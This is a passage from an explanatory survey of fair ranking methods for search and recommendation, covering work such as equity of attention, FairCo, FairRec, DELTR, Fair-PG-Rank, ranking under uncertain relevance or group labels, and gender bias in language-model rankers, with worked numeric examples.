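| Method | First places for Host A | First places for Host B | Gap after 100 searches |
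|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| Strict alternation | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| A new draw each time, 51% for Host A | about 51 | about 49 | about 8 on average |
| First place to whichever host keeps the gap smaller | 51 | 49 | 0 |

Under the last method, Host A comes first in the first search and Host B in the second, because by then Host B is owed more. They keep alternating, but Host A falls another 0.02 behind with every two searches, so around the fiftieth search it comes first twice in a row. The gap never exceeds 1. The random draw is also fair on average, but each draw is independent, so a run of luck for one host does not make the next draw favour the other.

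For longer lists, Biega and colleagues use an integer program, an optimisation whose unknowns are whole numbers. Here each unknown is 1 if a given item takes a given rank and 0 otherwise. Putting item i at rank j adds |A(i) + w(j) − R(i) − r(i)| to a total, where w(j) is the rank's share of attention and r(i) is the item's relevance share in the current search. The program finds the order with the lowest total among those whose DCG is at least θ times that of the sorted list.

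The choice of θ can determine whether rotation is allowed at all. In the example with two hosts, putting Host B first gives a list about 95% as good as the best one. A floor of 0.95 allows the rotation, while a floor of 0.97 rules it out and brings back the gap of 98.

Biega and colleagues tested the program on Airbnb listings in Boston (3,944), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), using guests' ratings as relevance. They first repeated one ranking per city 20,000 times and assumed all attention went to the top place. When they sorted by rating, the gap grew by the same amount with every search. Without a quality floor, the program stopped this growth and brought the gap close to zero once every n searches, where n is the number of listings in the city. They then cycled through seven rankings based on cleanliness, location and other ratings. Even a floor of 1, which allows no loss of quality,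 now worked very well, partly because many listings tied for the top rating and could swap places freely.

These favourable results depend on the listings having nearly equal ratings. In a test with 100 artificial items whose relevance fell exponentially, any floor of 0.5 or more left the sorted order unchanged. The searches were also simulated. A cycle of n searches is long, and if only the top place counts, a host in Geneva gets roughly one turn in 1,728 searches.

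Solving the program for thousands of listings at every search would take too long, so the team gave it only 100 candidates at a time, made up of the most relevant listings and those owed the most attention. Sometimes none of the listings owed attention could go first without lowering the ranking's quality below the required minimum. The program then put the most relevant listings first, and the gap started growing again.

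Biega and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the measure. It adds up everyone's gaps, so the total doesn't show how they are distributed. A total of 98 could mean that two hosts are each 49 away from their fair amount, or that 98 hosts are each 1 away.

Amortising also requires a running record of what every user's list contained. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (Sun, Pentyala and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that splits the running totals among several servers, none of which can read them alone. The servers add random noise before sending the result to the user's device, which does the re-ranking. In tests on three data sets, the method protected users' preferences without further loss of ranking quality.

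### Judging a random ranking against an ideal one

Under equity of attention, a site can make up for an item's low position in one kind of search by ranking it higher in another, even though the item may not suit both searches equally well. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, by Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, therefore considers each query separately. It holds that items of the same relevance grade should get the same average exposure over repeated searches. An ideal system always puts higher grades first and shuffles the items within each grade.

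Take a query with four results, where A and B are relevant and C and D are not, and suppose that attention halves with each place, giving weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In the ideal system, A and B share the first two places and get an average of 0.75 each, while C and D get 0.1875 each. To score a real system, Diaz and colleagues add up the squared differences between its exposures and the ideal ones. This distance splits into two useful parts:

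distance = disparity − 2 × relevance + a constant

Disparity is the sum of the squared exposures, which is lowest when every item has the same exposure. Relevance is the sum of each item's exposure times its ideal exposure. In this example the constant is 1.195.

| System | Disparity | Relevance | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, B, C, D | 1.328 | 1.195 | 0.133 |
| Always D, C, B, A | 1.328 | 0.563 | 1.398 |
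| All four in random order | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.316 |
| A and B shuffled, then C and D shuffled | 1.195 | 1.195 | 0 |

The best and worst fixed orders have the same disparity, so disparity alone is not a sufficient measure. Shuffling everything gives the lowest disparity but is further from the ideal than the best fixed order, because it wastes attention on C and D.

Most search engines produce scores, which Diaz and colleagues convert into random rankings using Plackett–Luce sampling. This method draws the first item with probability proportional to its score, removes it, draws the second from the rest in the same way, and so on. Raising the scores to a power controls how random the rankings are. If two items have scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the higher-scoring item comes first 80% of the time at a power of 1, 94% at a power of 2 and 50% at a power of 0.

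On search results and film ratings, this method kept more relevance at every level of disparity than random swaps that ignored the scores. Training a model directly on the distance from the ideal also helped modestly, raising a summary score for the trade-off between disparity and relevance from 0.229 to 0.238.

This standard cannot be used to detect bias in the relevance grades, and neither can exposure in proportion to relevance. Diaz and colleagues suggest a different target when grades are related to group membership.

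The *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a shared test built on this idea. Each competing system returned several rankings for the same query so the organisers could measure the average exposure of groups of authors.

### A controller that lifts groups that fall behind

On a site that is still learning what people like, relevance estimates change as new clicks arrive. Morik and colleagues designed a method for this situation, FairCo, which works like a thermostat. It measures how far each group has fallen behind and applies a correction in proportion. For each new reader, it sorts the items by

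estimated relevance + λ × shortfall

The system divides each group's average exposure by its average relevance and adds up the results over all readers so far. An item's shortfall is the highest group total minus its own group's total, so items in the group with the highest total get no bonus.

On the news site with ten right-leaning articles (relevance 0.51) and ten left-leaning ones (0.49), for example, the left-leaning group falls behind by another 0.38 each time the right-leaning articles come first. Morik and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so after six readers the left-leaning articles have a bonus of 0.023. This exceeds the 0.02 difference in relevance, so the seventh reader sees them first. That reduces the shortfall by 0.44, which returns the right-leaning articles to the top for the eighth reader. From then on, the two groups swap places almost every time.

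The left-leaning articles never catch up completely, because they get a bonus only while they have a shortfall. Their total shortfall stays at about 2 however many people visit, so after 1,000 readers it averages 0.002 per reader, compared with 0.38 without the controller. Morik and colleagues prove that the average shrinks in this way for any positive λ, provided that the relevance estimates have settled and that a group placed on top always gets at least as much exposure per unit of relevance as the group below.

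A larger λ corrects a shortfall sooner but can make the ranking swing back and forth. If the bonus exceeds 1, it outweighs any possible difference in relevance, so every article in the lagging group ranks above every article in the other.

In simulations with 30 news articles and 3,000 readers, the controller greatly reduced unfairness with a small loss in nDCG. It did so even when the first readers were all right-leaning, which would give right-leaning articles a lasting lead on a site that ranks by raw clicks. It did no worse than a linear program solved anew for each reader and needed much less computation. A test that personalised rankings of 100 films from five studios for each viewer gave similar results, though it also used simulated clicks.

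### Fairness to providers and to users

When a service gives every user a different list, it has many first places to distribute, and a provider with a small audience can reach that audience without displacing anyone else's favourite. Provider fairness concerns how the service divides exposure among the people behind the items, but pursuing it can reduce relevance more for some users than for others. User fairness, in this setting, concerns how the service divides that loss among users. For example, a music service could give every artist an audience by sending all the unpopular songs to the same listeners, who would bear the loss.

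Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, first measured how unequally exposure is distributed when each user gets the 20 most relevant items. On the music site Last.fm, with 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists, the less exposed half of the artists got 11% of all exposure. On Google Local, with 11,172 users and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan, the less exposed half of the businesses got 5% with a standard model that predicted ratings, but 32% with a score that divided a business's rating by its distance from the user. Using distance probably spreads exposure because users are in different places.

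The obvious remedy is to keep recommending whichever items have had the least exposure. This made exposure almost equal, but users got much less relevant lists, and some lost far more than others. Patro and colleagues therefore propose a minimum for each provider, which they compare to a minimum wage. With m users, n providers and k recommendations per user, the highest minimum that could apply to everyone is m × k / n, rounded down. (They treat each provider as having one item.)

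### How FairRec works

FairRec's first phase makes that many copies of each item. Users then take turns, each receiving the item they would like best among those that still have copies and are not already on their list. When the copies run out, the second phase continues the turns with no limit on copies until every list is full.

If three users each get two recommendations from a pool of four artists, there are six places, so the minimum is one place per artist.

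| | Artist P | Artist Q | Artist R | Artist S | Two most relevant | FairRec's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | P, Q | P, R |
| User 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | P, Q | Q, P |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | P, Q | S, P |

Sorting by relevance gives every user artists P and Q, so R and S appear on no list. In FairRec's first phase, User 1 gets P, User 2 gets Q because the only copy of P is taken, User 3 gets S, and User 1 gets R, the only artist left. In the second phase, Users 2 and 3 both get P. Each artist now appears on at least one list, and the popular P still appears on all three. User 2's list keeps the highest possible relevance, while User 1's has 71% of it and User 3's has 73%.

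The method guarantees that every provider appears on at least one list and that at least n − k providers reach the full minimum. The others may fall short because the first phase can end early, when the only copies left are of items already on the next user's list. For the Manhattan data with lists of 20, the minimum is 261 lists, and at least 835 of the 855 businesses are certain to reach it. On Last.fm, where artists far outnumber listeners, the minimum is only two lists at the same list length, and it rounds down to zero for lists of nine or fewer artists.

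For users, the guarantee is envy-freeness up to one item. User 1 prefers User 2's list, but would not if P were removed from it. In the first phase, users take turns picking, so a user who picks later likes their own pick at least as much as anything the earlier user takes in the next round. Only the earlier user's first pick can therefore cause envy. User 1's envy comes from the second phase, when User 2 also gets P. Patro and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds after this phase because every user with room left gets the best items still missing from their list. The guarantee is reassuring for a list of 20, but less so for a list of two, where one item is half the list. User 1 lost 29% even though the guarantee held.

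In the tests, FairRec's lists were almost as relevant as the sorted ones. Providers lost, on average, at most 20% of the exposure they had under sorting, and the losses fell on the very popular ones. Lowering the minimum exposure reduced the losses for both users and popular providers. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) adds FairRecPlus, a version that swaps items between users to improve their lists while keeping the same guarantees.

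Both guarantees assume that users pay equal attention to all k items and that the service computes everyone's list at once. These assumptions fit a weekly email of offers better than a feed, where the first item gets far more attention than the twentieth and users arrive one at a time.

### Recent methods for feeds and shops

Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, tested an earlier finding that guaranteeing each item a minimum exposure does not reduce users' utility. For example, if 1,000 listeners with varied enough tastes each get one song, ten artists can each reach 100 listeners while every listener still gets a favourite. The researchers found that this held for single recommendations but not for longer lists. With ten recommendations per user and the highest possible minimum, users' average utility fell by 15–25%. Popular items appeal to many users at once, so a longer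 list has to include more items that its user finds less relevant.

Part of the evidence that fairness constraints don't reduce recommendation quality is weaker than it looks. The film data had 943 users and 1,680 films, so with one recommendation per user, some films are never recommended and the minimum exposure can't rise above zero. The constraint therefore required nothing and couldn't reduce quality. The other two data sets had as many users as items, so the constraint did apply to them.

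Seputis and colleagues also simulated purchases of items in limited supply. A moderate minimum often increased the share of stock sold, because fewer buyers were sent to items that had already sold out. The minimum also raised the total value of sales, but they assumed that less popular items were worth more, so they warn against treating this as evidence about revenue.

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) adapts a trained model for companies that do not want to replace it, using an objective that combines accuracy with even exposure. It treats brands on Amazon and brewers on the review site RateBeer as providers. Its fairness measures give the best score when all providers have identical exposure, so a large brand with many suitable products counts as over-exposed if it appears more often than a small one.

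*FAIRGate* (Jain, Ayiku and Fletcher, 2026) takes a more flexible approach, using a language model to choose a fairness rule for each request from a fixed menu. For example, one rule moves less popular items up, and another leaves the list unchanged. Ordinary software then applies the rule and rejects the new list if it loses too much relevance. In a test on 1,000 users' film ratings, this raised the share of less popular films from 10.6% to 12.8% without lowering nDCG. However, applying the same rules in a fixed order produced more equal exposure across genres.

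The strongest evidence from a live service comes from Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DualRec, which reverses the usual task by looking for 200 suitable users for each new video. It favours users likely to like or comment, because creators can see likes and comments but not watch time.

Only about 30% of Kwai's users open the app on a given day, so DualRec needed to pick interested users who were also likely to visit. When it picked users without predicting visits, only 49% of them came the next day. Adding a model that predicted who would visit raised this to 82%. DualRec had also assigned more than 10,000 videos each to a few users, so the engineers capped the number at ten per user.

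To measure the effect on creators, Kwai divided users and creators into separate groups, so that people in the test group saw only videos by creators in that group. Otherwise, a video that gained viewers from DualRec could also have become more popular in the comparison group. DualRec controlled 2% of exposure. Its first version increased the number of new videos reaching 1,000 views by 11.7%, compared with a system that, much like FairRec, gave priority to videos with little exposure. In a 21-day test of the final version, the number of creators posting each day rose by 2.9%. None of the experiments reduced user satisfaction as Kwai measures it.

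Because 1,000 views is far more than the 200 users DualRec supplies, most of the gain came from the ordinary recommender, which had apparently learned from the first viewers' reactions. Early exposure can therefore start a helpful feedback loop as well as a harmful one. But DualRec is designed to satisfy creators and does not guarantee fairness. It sets no minimum exposure for any creator, and the published results do not show whether some groups of creators benefited more than others.

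### What equal totals can hide

Rotation makes results less stable. A provider's customers may arrive in bursts, and someone who repeats a search may not find the listing they saw yesterday, unless the site ties the order to the user as Singh and Joachims recommend. A smaller λ or a higher quality floor also reduces the movement but slows correction.

Totals can conceal unfairness between different kinds of search, an objection that is harder to answer. Suppose two equally relevant hosts compete in 100 searches for weekends in August and 100 for weekdays in February. If Host A is first in all the August searches and Host B in all the February ones, each has 100 first places and the overall gap is zero, but the gap within each month is 100. Measuring exposure for each query, as Diaz and colleagues recommend, would reveal the problem. But many queries are too rare for a site to rotate their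 results, and grouping similar queries requires someone to decide which differences matter.

Timing causes the same problem within a single query. In their 2022 review *Fair ranking*, Patro and colleagues point out that job candidates need to be seen before a vacancy is filled, and restaurants benefit most from being recommended to nearby customers at mealtimes. If a controller detects a candidate's shortfall in March and corrects it in April, total exposure evens out, but the job may already be filled. They also note that attention spills over from one part of a site to another. If a shop page suggests similar products, sellers with equal exposure in the main ranking can still get unequal exposure overall.

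Exposure to uninterested users is worth little, but counting the lists an item appears in doesn't show whether those users are interested. In the FairRec example, Artist R's only listener was User 1, with a relevance of 0.3, although User 2 liked R more. Assigning R to either user would satisfy the minimum. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) provides a way to check for this by recording expected exposure in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item.

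A site can measure fairness by clicks or sales instead of exposure. Morik and colleagues built a version of their controller that makes each group's clicks proportional to its relevance. They found that this aim differs substantially from fair exposure and that pursuing it can make exposure less fair.

The difference matters most when users are prejudiced. Suppose again that employers click on 10% of the men they look at and 8% of the equally qualified women. If the site estimates relevance from those clicks, a rule based on exposure gives women 20% less exposure than men, while a rule based on clicks gives both groups the same exposure. If the site instead has independent evidence that the two groups are equally qualified, the exposure rule gives them equal exposure, and the click rule gives women 25% more exposure than men to make up for the employers' behaviour.

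## Fair ranking when relevance or group membership is uncertain

The constraints described so far are defined as if each item's relevance and group were known. In practice, a model estimates relevance, and software may have to infer the group if nobody has recorded it. Errors in either estimate can make a constraint less effective or cause it to harm the people it is meant to help.

### Putting fairness into the training

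If a model scores some women too low but not others, a re-ranker can move women up as a group, but it can't identify which women's scores are too low. Training the model with fairness as an objective can change the scores themselves.

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, did this with a method called DELTR. It builds on ListNet, a standard training method that turns the scores s in a list into each item's probability of coming first:

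P(i) = e^s(i) / (sum over all items j of e^s(j))

ListNet adjusts the model until these probabilities are close to the ones that the training data imply. DELTR adds a penalty, so training minimises

prediction error + γ × max(0, E₀ − E₁)²

Here E₁ is the protected group's average probability of coming first, E₀ is the other group's, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose two men have scores of 2 and 1, and two women, the protected group, have scores of 1 and 0. Their probabilities of coming first are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The men average 0.37 and the women 0.13, so the penalty is about 0.05 × γ. The penalty would be zero if the women's average were higher than the men's.

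The penalty is based only on each applicant's chance of coming first in a lottery weighted by score, but the system ranks applicants by sorting their scores. If the six applicants' scores equal their relevances, from 0.82 down to 0.77, their chances in the lottery are almost equal and the penalty is only 0.000025 × γ. The sorted list still gives the women 45% less attention than the men. An engineer may therefore need a very large γ, and the values in the tests ranged from 3,000 to 50 million.

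In five tests on three data sets, leaving group membership out of the model's inputs was sometimes one of the best choices and sometimes one of the worst. One test ranked experts from the emails of a web standards body. The researchers had deliberately biased the training lists by placing male experts above equally expert women. A model that used each person's sex as an input put every woman at the bottom. A model without that input did best, and DELTR with a large γ did almost as well. Another test ranked engineering students by their predicted first-year grades. Students from public schools did better at university than private-school students with the same admission test scores. A model could account for this only if it used the type of school as an input, so leaving it out reduced both relevance and the public-school students' exposure.

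There is only thin evidence for Zehlike and colleagues' conclusion that fairness doesn't have to reduce relevance. The penalty raised relevance only where the researchers had introduced the bias themselves. It had no effect in the test on school types, because the public-school students already had more exposure than the others.

### Learning a stochastic ranking

Singh and Joachims's 2019 method, Fair-PG-Rank, covers every position by training a model to produce a stochastic ranking. It maximises

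average utility − λ × average disparity

over the training queries. Utility is nDCG, and disparity is the extent to which the rankings break the one-sided rule for proportional exposure. The model's scores feed a Plackett–Luce draw, which fills the list from the top with chances that depend on the scores. This makes training possible, because a small change in a score usually leaves a sorted list as it was, but always changes the probabilities in a draw slightly. The software draws some rankings, measures the utility and disparity of each, and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Working from a sample avoids going through every possible order, and *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) introduces a method that makes such training much cheaper.

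Singh and Joachims tested whether the method could detect a misleading feature. They generated 100 queries with ten documents each, averaging eight from a majority group and two from a minority group. A document's relevance was the sum of two features, but they replaced the second feature with zero for minority documents. As λ rose, the model learned to rely on the first feature, which was accurate for both groups. When they trained an ordinary model and applied their earlier re-ranking method, the rankings became less fair as they gave fairness more weight, because the re-ranker divided exposure according to scores that already contained the bias.

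The relevance labels in this test were correct, and only the features were faulty. The method cannot detect prejudice in the labels themselves.

A stochastic ranking also limits the effect of small errors in the scores. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) proves that in a Plackett–Luce ranking of m items, the total of all gains and losses in the items' shares of exposure is at most √(m − 1) times the largest error. For six applicants and an error of 0.011, the limit is about 2.5% of all exposure. In a sorted list, the same error could swap Man A and Man B, a total change of 22%.

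Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, object that a penalty on average disparity still allows large gaps on individual queries. With several groups, the total penalty can also fall while one group's position gets worse. For each query, their method chooses the stochastic ranking that maximises

(1 − λ) × expected DCG + λ × ordered weighted average of the groups' exposures

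The ordered weighted average sorts exposures from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Suppose three equally large groups have exposures of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.49. Moving 0.1 of exposure from the best-placed group to the worst-placed raises it to 0.52, so the formula gives a higher score to such transfers without anyone naming a protected group.

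During training, the method measures how much this objective falls when the system uses predicted instead of true relevance, and adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Dinh and colleagues report that it produces fairer rankings than DELTR and Fair-PG-Rank. It also needs less computation than an earlier method, because it only sorts a list at each training step instead of solving a linear program.

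### Comparing items in pairs

A recommender with millions of items rarely has a relevance label for everything on a page, but it records which items people click. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore measure how often Google's ranking model places a clicked item above another suitable item that the same user did not click. Pairwise fairness requires this rate to be the same for both groups. They compare only items that held users' interest equally after the click, so that clickbait does not count as a success.

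Overall accuracy can hide which group the mistakes favour. Take three items from group A and three from group B. In one ranking, A2 A3 B1 A1 B2 B3, the user clicks A1. In another, A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3, the user clicks B1. Both clicked items rank above two of the other five, but A1 ranks above two of the three items from the other group, while B1 ranks above none. Beutel and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups.

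To keep position from influencing the clicks, they put two randomly chosen items in second and third place, in random order, for a small share of queries. They used half of these pairs to train the model with an added penalty. The penalty is the correlation between the clicked item's group and the margin by which the model scores it above the other item, so it rises if the model recognises clicked items more reliably in one group. The other half of the pairs served to test the result on a live recommender:

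| Pairs | Other items' advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

An advantage of 35.6% means that the model was 1.356 times as accurate for other items as for the protected group's items. In most live experiments, the penalty did not change how much people used the service. But the group made up only about 0.2% of items, so these results are weak evidence of how the penalty would affect usage if the group were larger.

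The original model showed each group's items about as often as users preferred them, but that did not make it fair in this sense. Suppose users click on 10% of the items in one group and 8% in another, and a model predicts the group's average click rate for every item. Its predictions are correct on average for each group, but it ranks every clicked item from the second group below all items from the first. The penalty corrected the gap by making the model show the small group's items more often than their click rate alone would justify.

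Google knew the group of only a small percentage of items, so it could not re-rank them by group as users arrived. A fairness penalty applied during training requires group labels only for the training pairs.

### When a model knows one group better than another

Even correct probabilities can disadvantage a group if the model has less information about its members. Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, imagine a college that receives 12,000 applications for 500 places. Staff read them in ranked order and admit qualified applicants until the places run out. The model has detailed information about the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the rest 1%. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them 10%. About 200 of them are qualified, but the staff fill all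 the places from the majority's top 1,000 and never read a minority application.

Singh and colleagues propose randomizing the ranking to reflect uncertainty about merit. Their method draws a merit score for each candidate from the model's estimated distribution and sorts candidates by those scores, so a candidate with a 30% chance of being the best ranks first 30% of the time. The method does not use group membership, so it doesn't ensure that qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being reviewed.

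Rastogi and Joachims's criterion does use them. At every depth k, the list should contain the same share of each group's expected relevant members:

(expected relevant members of A in the first k) / (expected relevant members of A in total) = the same ratio for B

The expected number is the sum of the members' probabilities. Exact equality is usually impossible in a single list, so the algorithm keeps the difference small. It sorts each group by probability, then fills each place with the next person from whichever group leaves the smaller difference.

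Suppose group A has two candidates who are certain to be relevant and two who are certain not to be, while each of the four in group B has a probability of 0.5. Both groups have two expected relevant members. For first place, choosing from A would give shares of 50% and 0%, and choosing from B would give 0% and 25%, so the algorithm takes someone from B. It continues like this:

| Rank | Candidate | Share of A found | Share of B found | Gap | Gap if sorted by probability |
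|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (0.5) | 0% | 25% | 25 points | 50 points |
| 2 | A (1.0) | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 100 points |
| 3 | B (0.5) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 75 points |
| 4 | B (0.5) | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 50 points |
| 5 | A (1.0) | 100% | 75% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 6 | B (0.5) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Sorting by probability puts both good A candidates first, and its first four places contain an expected 3 relevant people, compared with 2.5 in the new order. From fifth place on, the running totals are equal. Rastogi and Joachims prove that the gap between the groups can't exceed half the sum of the shares that the two groups' top candidates contribute, which is 37.5 percentage points here.

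The criterion differs from the usual group constraints. Alternating between A and B would give these equally large groups equal representation, but the first four places would still include all of A's relevant members and only half of B's. The new order does not equalise exposure either, since group B gets 37% more than A over the eight places although both groups have the same average relevance.

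The criterion is arguably unfair to the second good candidate from A. An employer who interviews only the first four will miss this candidate, who is certain to be suitable, and see three people who each have an even chance. Rastogi and Joachims defend the criterion by comparing it with a lottery. A random order would, on average, find the same share of each group's relevant members at every depth, and they take this as their standard of fairness. Their order keeps this balance between groups but wastes less of the employer's time, since a random order would find an average of only two relevant people in the first four places. This defence works better for groups than for the candidate from A, who is passed over despite being known to be suitable.

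Human review after the ranking also matters. Rastogi and Joachims assume that the reviewer recognises relevant candidates perfectly and without bias. Under that assumption, a high rank gets a candidate of uncertain relevance reviewed but does not guarantee them the job, and the reviews supply data that can improve the model's estimates for the candidate's group.

Rastogi and Joachims also assume that the probabilities are correct on average within each group, but the criterion tolerates one important failure of this assumption. If a faulty model halves all of group B's scores, B's total also halves, so the shares and the order stay the same. Allocating exposure in proportion to relevance doesn't protect against this error. However, the criterion would also give the same places to a group whose members really were half as likely to be relevant, and the employer would then find fewer relevant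 candidates.

### Tests of the equal-opportunity criterion

Rastogi and Joachims compared their algorithm with other rules in 100 simulations, in which the model's relevance estimates had little uncertainty for one group and varying amounts for the other. They measured unfairness as the gap between the groups' shares, and gain as how many more relevant candidates a rule finds than a random order does, both summed over all ranks.

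| Rule | Unfairness, very unequal uncertainty | Unfairness, nearly equal uncertainty | Gain, very unequal uncertainty | Gain, nearly equal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity criterion | 1.07 | 1.02 | 10.44 | 14.58 |
| Sort by probability | 15.41 | 2.63 | 12.11 | 14.62 |
| Representation by group size | 11.09 | 2.42 | 10.07 | 14.49 |
| FA\*IR | 13.33 | 2.95 | 11.98 | 14.62 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 9.23 | 3.26 | 11.59 | 14.62 |
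| Sort by sampled relevance | 11.77 | 4.49 | 7.66 | 12.81 |
| Random order | 5.96 | 6.49 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm was bound to do well on unfairness because it minimises the gap used to measure it, so the gain is more informative. The criterion kept 86% of the gain from sorting by probability when uncertainty was very unequal, and almost all of it when uncertainty was nearly equal.

The researchers then trained a model on 2018 US Census survey data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and checked the rankings against people's actual incomes. The gap stayed close to zero for Black and white people in Alabama. For four racial groups in New York, it stayed smaller than under the other rules.

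Rastogi and Joachims also used the criterion to audit Amazon searches, comparing Amazon's own brands with other products. At some depths, Amazon's rankings had larger gaps than the equal-opportunity order, which may mean they favour the company's brands. Rastogi and Joachims call this inconclusive because they had to estimate relevance with their own model, while Amazon may also use information such as star ratings.

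### Guessing sex and race

Most of these methods require data on who belongs to which group, at least during training. Employers and lenders often lack this data, partly for legal reasons, and some use software to guess race or sex from names, addresses or photographs.

Because of these errors, a ranking can satisfy a constraint according to its labels but not in fact. Suppose 40% of the people whom the software labels as women are men, and 10% of those it labels as men are women. An operator who wants equal numbers puts five labelled women and five labelled men in the top ten. On average, these ten include 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 women. The constraint also gives the help intended for women to men mislabelled as women, but not to women mislabelled as men.

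In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested a LinkedIn re-ranking algorithm with the error rates of five tools that guess people's race or gender. The tools tended to label members of minorities as white, and one that analysed faces tended to label women as men. In simulations and three case studies with real data, these errors could leave the re-ranked lists much closer to the original unfair list than to the list correct labels would have produced. In some cases, re-ranking disadvantaged a group that had not been disadvantaged before. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using guessed labels unless they are extremely accurate.

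Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, keep the probabilities instead of turning them into labels. Their method limits the expected number of people from each group in the first k places:

sum of the first k people's probabilities of belonging to the group ≤ limit × (1 + slack)

In the example, each person labelled a woman has a 60% chance of being one, and each person labelled a man has a 10% chance of being a woman. Ignoring the slack, the top ten must include eight people labelled women and two labelled men for the expected number of women to be five, since 8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 5. About three of the eight people labelled women would be men. The correction can be large when the labels are poor.

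The slack is necessary because the true groups are unknown. If everyone has an even chance of being a man or a woman, the first two people will be of the same sex half the time, whatever order the system chooses. These imbalances average out over longer stretches, so the slack for the first k places can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√k. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can guarantee much less slack. Finding the best ranking under these limits is NP-hard, so they solve an easier version that allows fractions of a person in each place, then round the result to a real ranking.

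In a test on artificial data with error rates of 40% and 10%, the noise-aware method produced lists of 25 that scored 0.81 for how evenly they represented the groups, where 1 is the best score. Lists made without any constraint scored about 0.75. Three ordinary fairness methods scored at most 0.68 when set to demand near-equal representation, so they made the lists less fair than using no constraint. The noise-aware method kept at least 98% of the highest possible relevance.

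The gains were smaller on real data. On Google image results for occupations, the method scored 0.81 and ordinary methods scored at most 0.77. This test was harder because the software's probabilities were wrong. More than 75% of the pictures it rated as 25% to 50% likely to show a man did show one.

Sometimes an operator does not know which trait needs protection. *Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024) tests re-rankers that balance a list by age and sex, and points out that they do not guarantee balance for another trait, such as people's housing. It argues that adding random noise to the order can improve the balance for unknown traits. Because noise moves every list closer to a random one, it will usually also make the ranking somewhat less relevant.

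### Where groups intersect

A list can be balanced for sex and still leave out everyone in a group defined by both sex and race. Zehlike and colleagues give an example of four men and four women applying to college. The four highest scorers are three men and one woman. Replacing the lowest-scoring of these men with the next-highest-scoring woman gives two of each sex, but the new list, like the original, leaves out the only Black man and the only Black woman.

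A constraint can instead treat each combination of sex and race as a group. Ghosh and colleagues note that if every combination gets its fair share, so does each sex and each race. But this makes each group's share of a list smaller. Proportional shares in this top four would be one white man, one white woman and half a person from each of the four other combinations, so fairness would have to hold on average over many lists.

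Inferred group labels are less reliable when they combine two attributes. If software gets sex right for 90% of people and race for 80%, and the errors are independent, it gets both right for only 72%. Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested four combinations of sex and race on data from 3,251 chess players, multiplying the probabilities that two tools inferred from the players' names. Of the players given more than a 75% chance of being a non-white man, only 31% were. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method still scored 0.67, compared with about 0.61 for ordinary methods, and all of these methods did better than ranking without a constraint.

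Most trained rankers do not yet handle discrimination against intersecting groups. In their survey *Fairness in Ranking, Part II*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich found that none of the methods covered there did, including DELTR, Fair-PG-Rank and Beutel and colleagues' penalty. Rastogi and Joachims also leave the problem open. Their algorithm accepts any number of separate groups, so an operator could enter each combination as its own group, but the probabilities would then have to be accurate for every combination, including those with the fewest people to learn from.

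## Language models as rankers

A language model can often infer an applicant's sex and race from a CV, even if nobody records or guesses them, and either can affect the ranking. Services use language models at two stages. At retrieval, a model turns every text into an embedding, a vector like those in LinkedIn's search. Another model can then rank the retrieved candidates.

### Scores, pairs and whole lists

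A model can score candidates one at a time, as Indeed's does when it grades them from 1 to 5. It can also compare two candidates per prompt, and the system then ranks candidates by how many comparisons they win. Or it can take the whole list in one prompt and return it in order. With 25 candidates, scoring takes 25 prompts, comparing every pair takes 300, and ordering the whole list takes one. If a list is too long for one prompt, the model moves through it in overlapping groups of neighbouring items, sorting one group at a time.

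The choice of method can change which group benefits. In *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral on Wikipedia pages about men and women. When the models ordered whole lists, pages about women got between 99% and 103% of the exposure of pages about men. But when the models compared one relevant page about a woman with one about a man, Mistral put the woman first 0.42 times as often as the man, and Llama 2 put her first 1.87 times as often.

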